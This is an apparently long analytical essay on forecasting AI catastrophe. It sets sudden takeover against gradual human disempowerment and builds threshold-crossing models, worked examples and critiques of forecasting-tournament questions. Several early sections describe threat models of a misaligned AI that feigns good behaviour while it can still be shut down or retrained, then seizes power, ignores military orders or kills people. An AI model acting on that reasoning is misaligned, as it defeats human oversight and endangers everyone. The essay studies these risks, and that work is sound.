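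The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. In a much richer economy, a small share of the land and energy could keep everyone alive. It is unclear whether people would keep a legal claim to that share once they could no longer defend it.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, answers the objection that people would see the change coming and stop it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he cites the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, though the aristocrats did not starve.

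*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority.

### Slow decline with a sudden end

*What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes both slow and sudden harm. Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. A police force can ask an AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI may do this by suppressing complaints. Companies and legislators would make similar mistakes, and people would correct them for a while. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to correct. There might never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

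Sudden harm would come from AI systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems behave well while doing so earns them more trust, but they have less reason to once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures set off many others. It could also happen without bloodshed. Military leaders might give an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and discover that every other response fails for the same reason.

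He adds that very fast progress would make his story less likely and a surprise takeover more likely, because society would not have time to spread AI through its institutions first.

Judging by history, a catastrophe also seems more likely to be slow. Most empires declined over decades or centuries, and mass extinctions usually took thousands or millions of years. The end-Permian extinction wiped out about 96% of species, and estimates of its length range from 200,000 to 15 million years. Even at today's high rate of extinction, losing three quarters of all species would take about 37,500 years. If these cases are the right reference class, a forecaster should initially expect an AI catastrophe to last years or longer.

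The evidence is weaker than it looks. A long mass extinction can consist of many quick extinctions, which fossils rarely reveal. The dates of an empire's decline depend on what a historian counts as its beginning and end. The list of empires also suggests that declines have become faster, which makes the older cases a poor guide to the next one.

### Why an attack would be sudden

A more serious problem with the historical cases is that the people in them had no means of causing mass destruction quickly. Before 1945, no army could destroy a city with a single bomb. People can also adapt to slow threats, so human extinction is more likely to come from something too fast or too cunning to adapt to. This is a good argument about extinction, but it applies less well to displacement, because people may adapt to losing influence by accepting it.

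A misaligned AI that could plan ahead would have a reason to avoid gradual harm. If it resisted people while it was weak, they could shut it down or retrain it. It would do better to cooperate until it could win, and then act before anyone could respond. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI that left them alone would risk facing a rival. Such an AI might cause no recorded harm until the day it attacked.

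Testing might not reveal the danger. As Christiano points out, if developers give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes a good way to gain power.

How suddenly an AI could attack depends partly on how quickly it pulls ahead of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Bostrom defines "takeoff" as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, which is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes or days. The review also distinguishes the growth of capabilities from their spread through the economy. If capabilities jump inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changes, outsiders will see little until the developer releases the system, so a slow economic transition is weak evidence against a sudden attack.

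*Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues 143 lines of reasoning in the debate over existential risk from AI, includes the counterargument that physical and infrastructural limits would prevent a fast takeover, so society would have time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the first AI that tries to eradicate humanity may be too weak to do it, and that people would learn from the failed attempt. The case for a sudden attack therefore requires an AI that is both very capable and good at judging when it is strong enough to win.

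### Would people stand by?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks both extend present trends into the future and treat the public as onlookers. He also thinks they include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

He starts with the way people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the public's response to AI will depend on what people believe about it as well as on what it does. Whether workers blame AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them.

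Beliefs can then lead to organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 campaign by Hollywood writers for rules on its use. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, facing a bloc of "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

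Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Single decisions can have lasting effects. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between railway companies over track width, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to spread the same width in the United States. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

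His last group of mechanisms is psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it. Both reactions could contribute to the political conflict.

Together these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, possibly before it exists. The expectation could even turn out to be wrong because it leads people to stop the technology. The sudden event in this account would be a revolt, revolution or war between people, which could appear in an ordinary list of wars.

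Some of the criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh does consider self-correction, since she draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries and describes a society that gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution, but expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make it harder. The Luddites are also an awkward example, because they failed to stop the factories and Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

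He does not rule out an AI takeover, and he accepts that a gradual scenario could last a long time before a revolution interrupted it. A failed revolt could also strengthen the existing order. He gives no method for estimating how likely each path is, so his critique is a better reason for forecasters to widen their range of outcomes than to shift its centre.

### The case for a tolerable balance

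A more optimistic argument draws on biology, where animals with conflicting aims often settle into arrangements that both can tolerate. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves wander near their young. The wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. People avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and almost entirely ignore most plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would probably trade with people, avoid them or ignore them.

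The optimists have a reasonable answer to the objection that a superhuman AI would be far stronger than any animal. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so strength alone does not determine which option is easiest. Communication would also make cooperation easier. People cannot hire ants to inspect pipes because they cannot explain the job, but people and AI can already talk to each other.

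The examples are poorly chosen because they leave out species that did not survive alongside humans, such as the large mammals that humans helped wipe out in prehistory. Plankton do well because people have little use for most of the open ocean. An AI that needed land and electricity would compete with people much more directly than people compete with plankton.

Some optimists also accept that an AI might keep people roughly as people keep domestic cats, and argue that this need not be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues use cattle on an industrial farm to illustrate the same loss of control. Cats and cattle both depend on owners they cannot influence for food and shelter, but their lives are very different.

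### How many people would die?

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill everyone. It could burn plants and animals for energy and use the sun's energy too. It might not even need to touch people, because the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to capture its light.

Christiano replied to the post that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. He estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, a short time for an AI with billions of years ahead of it. Humanity already spends more than a trillionth of its resources, which he puts at $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on many other causes. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them.

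Christiano still thought mass death quite likely, mainly because of competition. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI without rivals, but in a war between AIs, one side could lose a large share of everything by waiting a few days. Weak AIs might also kill people during a takeover because they had no safer way to control them, and some AIs might dislike people or want the Earth for a particular purpose. If AIs do expand at full speed, Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more plausible danger than AIs enclosing the sun. Of the causes of death discussed, climate damage is the most like habitat loss.

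Soares answered that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He expects that making an AI care even a little about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he does not foresee long fights over resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave estimates in the thread and later lowered them. His estimates, like Christiano's, are conditional on a takeover having happened.

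| Estimate | Chance that most people die | Chance that more than 99% die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, for a completely indifferent AI | Near certain | Near certain | Near certain |
| Greenblatt, first version | At least 50% | 50% | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, after his edit | 40% | 20% | Not given |

If we take the smallest toll in each of Greenblatt's ranges, 99% of people die with a probability of 20%, and half die with a further probability of 20%. The expected toll is then about 30% of humanity, or roughly 2.4 billion people, and the full ranges would give a higher figure. His later essay for Redwood Research, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, concludes that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely.

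None of these figures measures deaths from indifferent expansion alone, since they also include deaths from attacks and from wars between AIs. If Christiano is right about the causes, expansion without competition would kill far fewer people than these totals. The disagreement is about whether AIs would care about people at all and whether they would have rivals.

### What would favour each view

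The scenarios predict different things in the years before any catastrophe, so some observations would support one of them over the others.

| View | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Sudden attack | AI systems behave well in tests but deceive people when they appear to believe that nobody is checking; laboratories hold systems far more capable than any they release |
| Indifferent expansion | AI-run businesses take more and more land, water and electricity, necessities become less affordable, and the people affected cannot stop it |
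| Displacement | Output rises while people's share of income and decisions falls, and governments respond less to voters |
| Accumulation before a trigger | Shocks of similar size spread further and take longer to repair |
| Resistance by the public | Strikes, laws and boycotts change how companies use AI, and countries move further apart |
| Tolerable balance | AI systems with conflicting aims keep agreements that they could profitably break |

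Some reassuring observations barely help distinguish these views. Good behaviour from an AI that people can still shut down is consistent with both a tolerable balance and an AI that is waiting to attack. Rising wages are consistent with both a healthy economy and the early stage of displacement in the model by Kulveit and colleagues. A failed attack would be mixed evidence, because it would show that some AIs have dangerous aims and that people can catch them.

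A better test would be a country that restricts AI while its rivals do not. Christiano expects such a country to fall behind economically and militarily, while Jedlička expects different political systems to stay on different paths. Gradual disempowerment becomes less likely if the restrictions survive several years of slower growth than in rival countries, and more likely if government after government abandons them under competitive pressure even though most voters want to keep them.

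## Modelling slow harm as a quantity that drifts towards a limit

Forecasters who set aside the casualty tail can instead treat the harm as a quantity that changes a little every year. This requires four definitions.

The harm rate, r(t), is the amount of harm per year at time t. Accumulated harm, H(t), is its running total:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds

For the activity that kills 200,000 people a year, H reaches 10 million after 50 years, or about 17 million if the rate grows by 2% a year. Neither calculation requires dividing the deaths into separate events.

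The stock, X(t), is whatever the harm erodes, such as the area of a forest, the number of fish in a lake or the influence people have over their government. Many stocks have a critical level below which, for example, a species can no longer replace its dead or citizens can no longer regain a power they have lost.

Committed harm, such as an extinction debt, is the harm that would still follow if an activity stopped today. Suppose each year of an activity causes 200,000 deaths, spread evenly over the next 40 years. Ten years of it will eventually cause two million deaths, but only 250,000 will have occurred by the end of the tenth year. A register of deaths would show the same total for an activity that kills 25,000 people a year immediately and causes no later deaths.

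### Jumps and drift

An event-based model adds up separate losses:

L(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, which arrive at random at a steady rate, and each Z is the size of one event. The total loss is the sum of these sizes, so it does not change between events. Insurers have long used this model, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses it as a starting point for losses from AI catastrophes.

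A drifting stock moves all the time:

X(t) = x₀ − vt + σW(t)

The stock starts at x₀ and falls by v a year on average. W(t) is a Wiener process, a random path whose change over t years follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance t. The volatility σ sets the size of the random movements, so after t years the stock is typically within σ√t of its trend. It can rise for a while, as many real stocks do. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) uses the same process for patients' health, because health fluctuates even when it is getting worse.

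### When the stock reaches the limit

Let d be the distance between the starting level and the critical level, and T the date of the threshold crossing. The chance that the stock has crossed by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((vt − d) / (σ√t)) + e^(2vd/σ²) × Φ(−(vt + d) / (σ√t))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The first term is the chance that the stock is below the limit at time t. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and has since climbed back.

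Ecologists report the two probabilities separately. *A comparison of population viability measures* defines the "risk of decline" as the share of simulated populations at or below a threshold at the end of the period, and the "probability of quasi-extinction" as the share that fell below it at least once. The second is the one to use if crossing the limit does permanent damage.

The crossing date follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with a mean of d/v and a standard deviation of √(dσ²/v³). Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review its uses, from machine failure to the length of strikes. In the strike model, the stock is the distance between the positions of workers and managers, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero.

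If the stock instead rises by an average of u a year, it may never reach the limit. The chance that it ever does is e^(−2ud/σ²).

### A worked example

An invented stock starts at 100 and has a critical level of 40. It falls by 2 points a year on average, with a volatility of 5. The distance d to the critical level is 60, so the mean crossing time is 60/2 = 30 years, and the standard deviation is √(60 × 25/8), or about 14 years.

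Over 20 years, vt is 40 and σ√t is 22.4. The first term is Φ(−0.89), about 18.6%, and the second is e^9.6 × Φ(−4.47), about 5.7%, so the chance of a crossing within 20 years is about 24%. By year 30, the mean crossing time, the chance is 59%. It is above half because a few very late crossings raise the mean.

The other inputs matter too:

- Doubling the volatility to 10 leaves the mean at 30 years but raises the 20-year chance to 47%.
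- If 10 points of decline are always already committed, people have to stop the activity before the stock falls below 50, and the chance that they miss that point within 20 years is 41%.
- If a new policy makes the stock rise by half a point a year from the start, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is about 9%.

Biologists make similar forecasts for rare animals. The Devils Hole pupfish lives in a single water-filled cavern in Nevada. *Digging the pupfish out of its hole* estimated the population's growth and its variance from counts of the fish, and put the chance of extinction in the wild within 20 years at 28–32%. The true risk is probably higher, because the model has no explicit term for inbreeding or catastrophes.

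### What a quiet record is worth

Suppose that after 20 years the stock has fallen to 60 and nothing dramatic has happened. It is now 20 points from the limit, and the formula gives a 64% chance that it will cross the limit in the next ten years.

A forecaster who counts only events sees 20 years without one. Laplace's rule of succession, a common tool for such cases, starts by treating every possible yearly probability of an event as equally likely. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next ten years are also quiet is 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 30/31 = 21/31, so the chance of at least one event is 10/31, or 32%. That is half the figure from the drift model, and the estimate falls with each further quiet year.

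The gap between the models depends on the level of the stock after the 20 quiet years. At 80, the chance of a crossing in the next ten years would be 15%, and at 45 it would be 96%. Laplace's rule gives 32% whatever the level.

A forecaster who knows that the stock is falling should not be reassured by the lack of a crossing so far, even if she cannot measure the stock. The table gives the chance of a first event or crossing in the next ten years, given only that there has been none so far.

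| Quiet years so far | Laplace's rule | Drift model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 48% | 24% |
| 20 | 32% | 45% |
| 30 | 24% | 53% |
| 40 | 20% | 56% |

In later decades the drift model's figure levels off below 60%, because a stock that has survived that long has probably been lucky and is well above its trend.

When a forecaster doesn't know how often events occur, each year without an event makes a high rate less plausible, because frequent events would probably have produced one already. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* applies this reasoning to humans. If the yearly chance of extinction had always been 1 in 10,000, humans would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving 200,000 years. The paper rules out rates above 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about 1 in 14,500.

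That inference is valid only if the rate is constant. In the drift model, the danger depends on how far the stock has fallen, so a quiet start is normal even for a stock heading towards the limit. The chance of no crossing in 20 years is 76% if the stock falls by 2 points a year and 99% if it has no drift. Twenty quiet years are therefore only 1.3 times as likely without the decline as with it, which makes them very weak evidence that the stock is not declining, and measurements of the stock are much better evidence.

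### Growth, feedback and recovery

Real stocks seldom fall at a constant speed. AI-run industry that starts with 1% of a resource and doubles its share every year takes up all of it in log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years, but holds only 8% after three. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from those three years would expect the rest to last another 39 years, but it would last less than four.

When the share grows exponentially, the model should use its logarithm, which rises at a constant speed. The distance to the limit is ln(100) = 4.61 and the drift is ln(2) = 0.69 a year, so the mean time to reach it is again 6.6 years. With a volatility of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 1.1 years. Exponential growth cannot continue for ever. If it slows as the resource fills up, following the usual S-shaped curve, the share is only about half after 6.6 years and reaches 90% after about ten.

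Another option is to measure change against "running time" instead of calendar time. Lee and Whitmore describe models that do this, using measures such as a car's mileage or a railway worker's exposure to diesel exhaust. A forest's decline may be fairly steady per hectare cleared even when the pace of clearing changes every year. The forecaster can then predict the clearing separately.

Feedback makes a decline speed up. Suppose the stock in the worked example loses 2 points a year plus 5% of whatever it has already lost. Without random movements, it reaches 40 after about 18 years instead of 30. If it instead regains 5% of its losses each year, it settles at 60, where the gain balances the steady loss of 2 points a year. Even then, random movements would take the stock below 40 about a tenth of the time.

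These cases are hard to distinguish using early data. After ten years, the stock would on average be 74 with feedback, 80 with steady drift and 84 with recovery. The random movements over those ten years have a standard deviation of 13 to 21 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest averages.

Strong feedback can also create the limit. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a person's ability to adapt as a stock that grows through exploration and shrinks when AI does the exploring. For a given amount of exploration, the model can have two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with an unstable threshold between them. Ability recovers from a setback if it stays above the threshold, but otherwise falls to zero even if the person uses AI no more than before.

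*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports simulations of a whole society that behave in a similar way. Human capability and AI capability are each measured on their own scale from 0 to 1. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. Better AI gives people more reason to delegate, and they forget more of what they delegate. The threshold for this drop, at an AI capability of about 0.85, appears for every combination of parameters tested, but its position depends on the parameters. The results give reason to look for such a threshold in real societies, but they don't estimate where it would lie.

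### Slow decline that ends in a collapse

A declining stock can also make a sudden disaster more likely, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where years of damage prepare the way for a triggering event. The simplest model adds the two kinds of harm:

total harm = ∫ r(s) ds + Z₁ + Z₂ + …

Carpenter and colleagues use a version of this, a drifting process with random jumps. In its basic form, the jumps arrive at a constant rate, however far the process has drifted. To represent accumulation before a trigger, a forecaster has to let the jump rate depend on the stock.

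Suppose the chance of a collapse is 0.1% a year when the stock is at 100 and doubles with every 10 points lost. If the stock falls steadily by 2 points a year, the annual chance doubles every five years. The chance of a collapse is about 2% in the first decade, 8% in the second and 29% in the third, provided none has happened earlier. A constant 0.1% a year would give about 1% in each decade.

The size of the collapse may well be heavy-tailed. If the collapse is a war, the forecaster can reasonably use the casualty tail to estimate its death toll, but the number of past wars per century is a poor guide to how soon it will happen. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average jump is finite, so the forecaster would have to cap the toll at the world's population.

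Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, makes the bolder claim that crossing a threshold can itself produce heavy-tailed losses. In this model, a control parameter of an AI system, such as the computing power used in training, fluctuates at random. Losses occur only when the parameter rises above a critical value and the system jumps to a harmful state.

A heavy tail does follow if the loss is enormous just past the threshold and shrinks further out. A loss above y then occurs only if the parameter lands in a narrow strip beyond the threshold, which has a probability roughly proportional to the strip's width. If the loss is proportional to the overshoot raised to the power −q, the width is proportional to y^(−1/q), so the losses follow a power law with a = 1/q. But it is hard to think of a real system in which barely crossing a limit does more damage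 than crossing it by a wide margin.

If the loss instead grows as a power of the overshoot, it has a power-law tail only if the overshoot already has one. The paper's proof first requires the overshoot that corresponds to a loss of y to shrink towards zero as y rises, but later gives a formula in which it increases with y. These cannot both be true, so the heavy tail is an assumption of the model and not a consequence of crossing the limit.

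A mixture distribution is a more modest way to bring back heavy tails. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses the example of a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. Delays usually follow the distribution for older machines, but with a small probability ε they come from a heavy-tailed one. Experts choose ε at first and revise it as records accumulate. For slow harm, ε would have to rise as the stock falls.

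### The largest loss and the total loss

Insurers use two measures that help to separate sudden harm from slow harm. Occurrence exceedance probability is the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds some sum, and aggregate exceedance probability is the chance that the year's losses together exceed it.

*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) uses four simulated years to compare the probability that a year's largest loss exceeds a threshold with the probability that its total loss does. The first and fourth years each have one loss of 100, the second has none, and the third has losses of 500 and 300. No single loss exceeds 500, so the largest-loss probability at 500 is zero. Only the third year's total, 800, exceeds 500, so the total-loss probability at 500 is 25%. The two probabilities are identical if a year can't have more than one event, but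 they can differ greatly if several are likely.

The chance of at least one war above a given size is a largest-loss probability. Any estimate of existential risk is also one if it follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of a catastrophe, quoted by Kasirzadeh, as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

Slow harm can be almost certain to exceed a limit over a year while having almost no chance of exceeding it in a single event. If an activity kills 200,000 people a year, one at a time, the chance that a single loss exceeds 100,000 deaths is practically zero, but the chance that the year's total does is practically 100%.

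Even the total-loss probability can miss slow harm if the period is too short. One-year measures are standard in the industry (Assa 2026, *NatPar*). In the same example, the chance that a year's total exceeds one million is also practically zero, although the total over 50 years is 10 million. For slow harm, a forecaster should estimate the chance that H(t) exceeds some level over decades.

Insurers have little reason to calculate this themselves. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers cannot cover diffuse harms to society because nobody can sue over them. Insurers do worry about "accumulation risk" from AI, but they mean many policyholders suffering losses from the same cause, possibly all in one afternoon. An example is a fault at one of the three companies behind more than 80% of deployments.

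### When the inputs are guesses

The worked example assumes a known stock, limit, drift and volatility. In practice, any of them may be a guess.

The modeller must first choose which stock to track. For human influence over society, Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong influence. They add that the scale is not calibrated, has no universal threshold, and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Two reasonable stocks, such as workers' share of income and voters' effect on policy, could move in opposite directions. It is better to model them separately, since their average could stay level while one of them collapsed.

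If nobody can observe the stock directly, a forecaster can use a marker, as doctors use the count of certain immune cells to follow the progress of AIDS. Lee and Whitmore warn that markers can lead or lag the process they track. A lagging marker would still look healthy after the stock had crossed its limit.

The limit is usually harder to estimate than the stock. Climate scientists have studied such limits more than most, under the name of tipping points. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, lists several reasons why they are hard to predict:

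- A fast change can tip a system before it reaches the level that would tip it under slow change, so the limit depends on speed.
- A system may have more than two stable states. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have found four, including two in which only the north or only the south has collapsed.
- Systems near a tipping point tend to recover more slowly from disturbances, which can serve as a warning but does not show which state comes next.
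- Nobody can check the methods against earlier cases of human-made climate tipping, because there are none.

Warning signals also need long, unbroken records, which *Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes as scarce even for the climate. There may be no limit to find. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold, and suggests that varied, adaptable systems may change gradually instead. The evidence is thinner still for disempowerment, where *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists finding the critical thresholds as research still to be done.

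A forecaster can carry this uncertainty by giving each input several values with a weight on each, running the formula for every combination, and averaging the probabilities. Putting the average inputs into the formula once would give a different answer. In the worked example, suppose the limit is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60, and the drift equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4 points a year. These are the chances of a crossing within 20 years:

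| Fall per year | Limit at 20 | Limit at 40 | Limit at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 2 points | 5% | 24% | 60% |
| 4 points | 55% | 86% | 98% |

The average is 37%, compared with 24% for the middle values alone. The spread matters as much as the average because it shows that the result depends mostly on two unmeasured numbers. *On competing risk and degradation processes* gives the mathematics for a limit that can take a continuous range of values, where the crossing time follows a mixture of inverse Gaussian distributions.

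More years of data make the estimate of drift more precise, but slowly. Its error is about σ divided by the square root of the number of years, however often the stock is measured. After 20 years the error is 5/√20, or 1.1 points a year, and reducing it to half a point would take a century. Still, 20 years of data help. If the limit is known to be 40 and the stock has fallen from 100 to 60 in that time, the weight on a drift of 2 rises from a third to 71%. The chance of crossing the limit in the next ten years is then 62%, close to the 64% it would be if the drift were known to be 2.

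Measurements of the stock would help more than records of past crossings. As Lee and Whitmore note, the mean crossing time depends on the ratio of distance to drift, so a stock that is far from its limit and falling fast can have the same mean as one that is close and falling slowly.

The same 20 years reveal much less about the limit. If the stock has fallen to 60 without a collapse, the limit must be below 60, but the record doesn't show where. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the first fall of 20 points has a 20% chance of crossing it. As long as no collapse happens, the chance rises to 25% for the next 20 points, then 33%, then 50%. It rises because each safe step rules out some possible limits and brings the stock closer to those that remain.

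## Forecast questions and indicators for slow harm

A model of a drifting stock gives probabilities for questions that tournament organisers rarely ask. Many of their catastrophe questions set a time limit or a minimum level of harm that a gradual decline would not meet. Forecasters could answer such questions accurately for decades while a slow harm grew.

### Ten per cent in five years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. By Hadshar's count, the participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that he and his colleagues asked about human extinction and about "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

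The five-year limit excludes nearly all slow harm. At 7.9 million deaths a year, air pollution kills about 0.5% of the world's population in five years. Ignoring births, something that killed just under 10% of the people alive in every five-year period would kill nearly half of humanity in 30 years (1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%) without meeting the definition.

The extinction questions counted a decline of any speed, as long as it finished by the date in the question. A decline that became unavoidable in 2080 and ended in extinction in 2150 would count as a "no" for 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that criticises such estimates, reports that the median forecast for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

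Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, asks whether governments' response to such a toll would be insufficient. Its 22 forecasters put the chance at 69%. The title doesn't require the deaths to happen quickly, so just over 40,000 deaths a year for 25 years could meet the condition. It would be hard to decide which deaths AI had caused. If people died from the smoke of power stations that supply data centres, whoever resolves the question would have to accept a modelled estimate.

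### Sceptics, worriers and the next thousand years

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI was a serious danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse must begin before 2100 and keep either annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years.

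A 30-year decline would count under this definition if it went far enough. But the population threshold of one million is about one in 8,000 of the people alive today, and world output is now more than a hundred times the $1 trillion threshold. If people lost all influence over society but lived on in a rich economy run by AI, the answer would still be "no".

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes up to the year 3023: extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in average life evaluation (people's own rating of their lives) to below 4 out of 10. The last two outcomes are defined by levels, so a 30-year decline counts as much as a sudden one. But the fall in life evaluation has to come from misalignment, accidents or misuse, so displacement by AI systems that do what their owners ask might not qualify.

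| Question | Sceptics' median | Worriers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

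For 2100, the sceptics' forecast for the wider outcomes is more than 60 times their forecast for existential catastrophe, while the worriers' forecast less than doubles. The gap between the groups shrinks from about 170-fold to less than fivefold. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about particular outcomes and dates. The wider forecasts also cover sudden attacks and deliberate misuse, so they are not estimates of slow harm.

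The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, but their median for "none by 3023" implies a total of 30%. Medians of separate answers need not add up, so this isn't necessarily an error, but a reader can't combine them into a single curve.

Unintentional extinction is the outcome closest to habitat loss. The worriers thought it only a quarter as likely as intentional extinction.

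Another question did ask about a gradual change. Participants gave the year by which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worriers' median answer was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

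### Asking about the quantity

A forecast question can instead ask for the value of a quantity at fixed dates, such as workers' share of national income in 2030, 2035 and 2040. The question resolves when a named statistical office publishes the figure. It should state which release counts, because offices revise their figures. Metaculus has collected such forecasts from the public and a group of professional forecasters for 30 Our World in Data measures of progress over the next century.

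For such a question the forecaster gives a whole distribution. A standard score is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the value will be x or less, y is the actual value, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters all expect a share of 56%, with bell curves whose standard deviations are 1, 2 and 4 points. If the actual share is 54%, they score 1.45, 1.20 and 1.33. The narrowest forecast does worst because it is too confident, but it would do best if the share were 56%.

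The early dates are useful because they allow forecasts to be scored within a few years. A forecaster who expects a fall of half a point a year will score differently from one who expects no change, long before either knows whether a catastrophe is coming.

### Asking for a date

A forecaster can also predict when a quantity will first pass a limit. The question has to allow the answer "never within the period" and state whether a brief crossing counts.

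The easiest way to score a forecast of a date is to turn it into several yes-or-no questions and give each a Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crossing by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 45% by 2040, and another gives 2%, 5% and 10% for the same dates. If the crossing comes in 2037, their scores add up to 0.38 and 0.81. If no crossing has come by 2040, the totals are 0.28 and 0.01.

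The formula for threshold crossings can give the probability that an indicator will pass a set limit. If no official data series exists for the indicator, a panel can decide whether the limit has been passed. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues would count "powerful AI" as achieved once more than 60% of a standing panel of American economists agreed that AI had outperformed humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields.

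Both sides have to trust the panel. One question in the same study was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of existential risk by 2030. The median worrier would have cut their forecast from 25% to 6% if that happened. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven would not have changed theirs.

### Asking whether people could still reverse it

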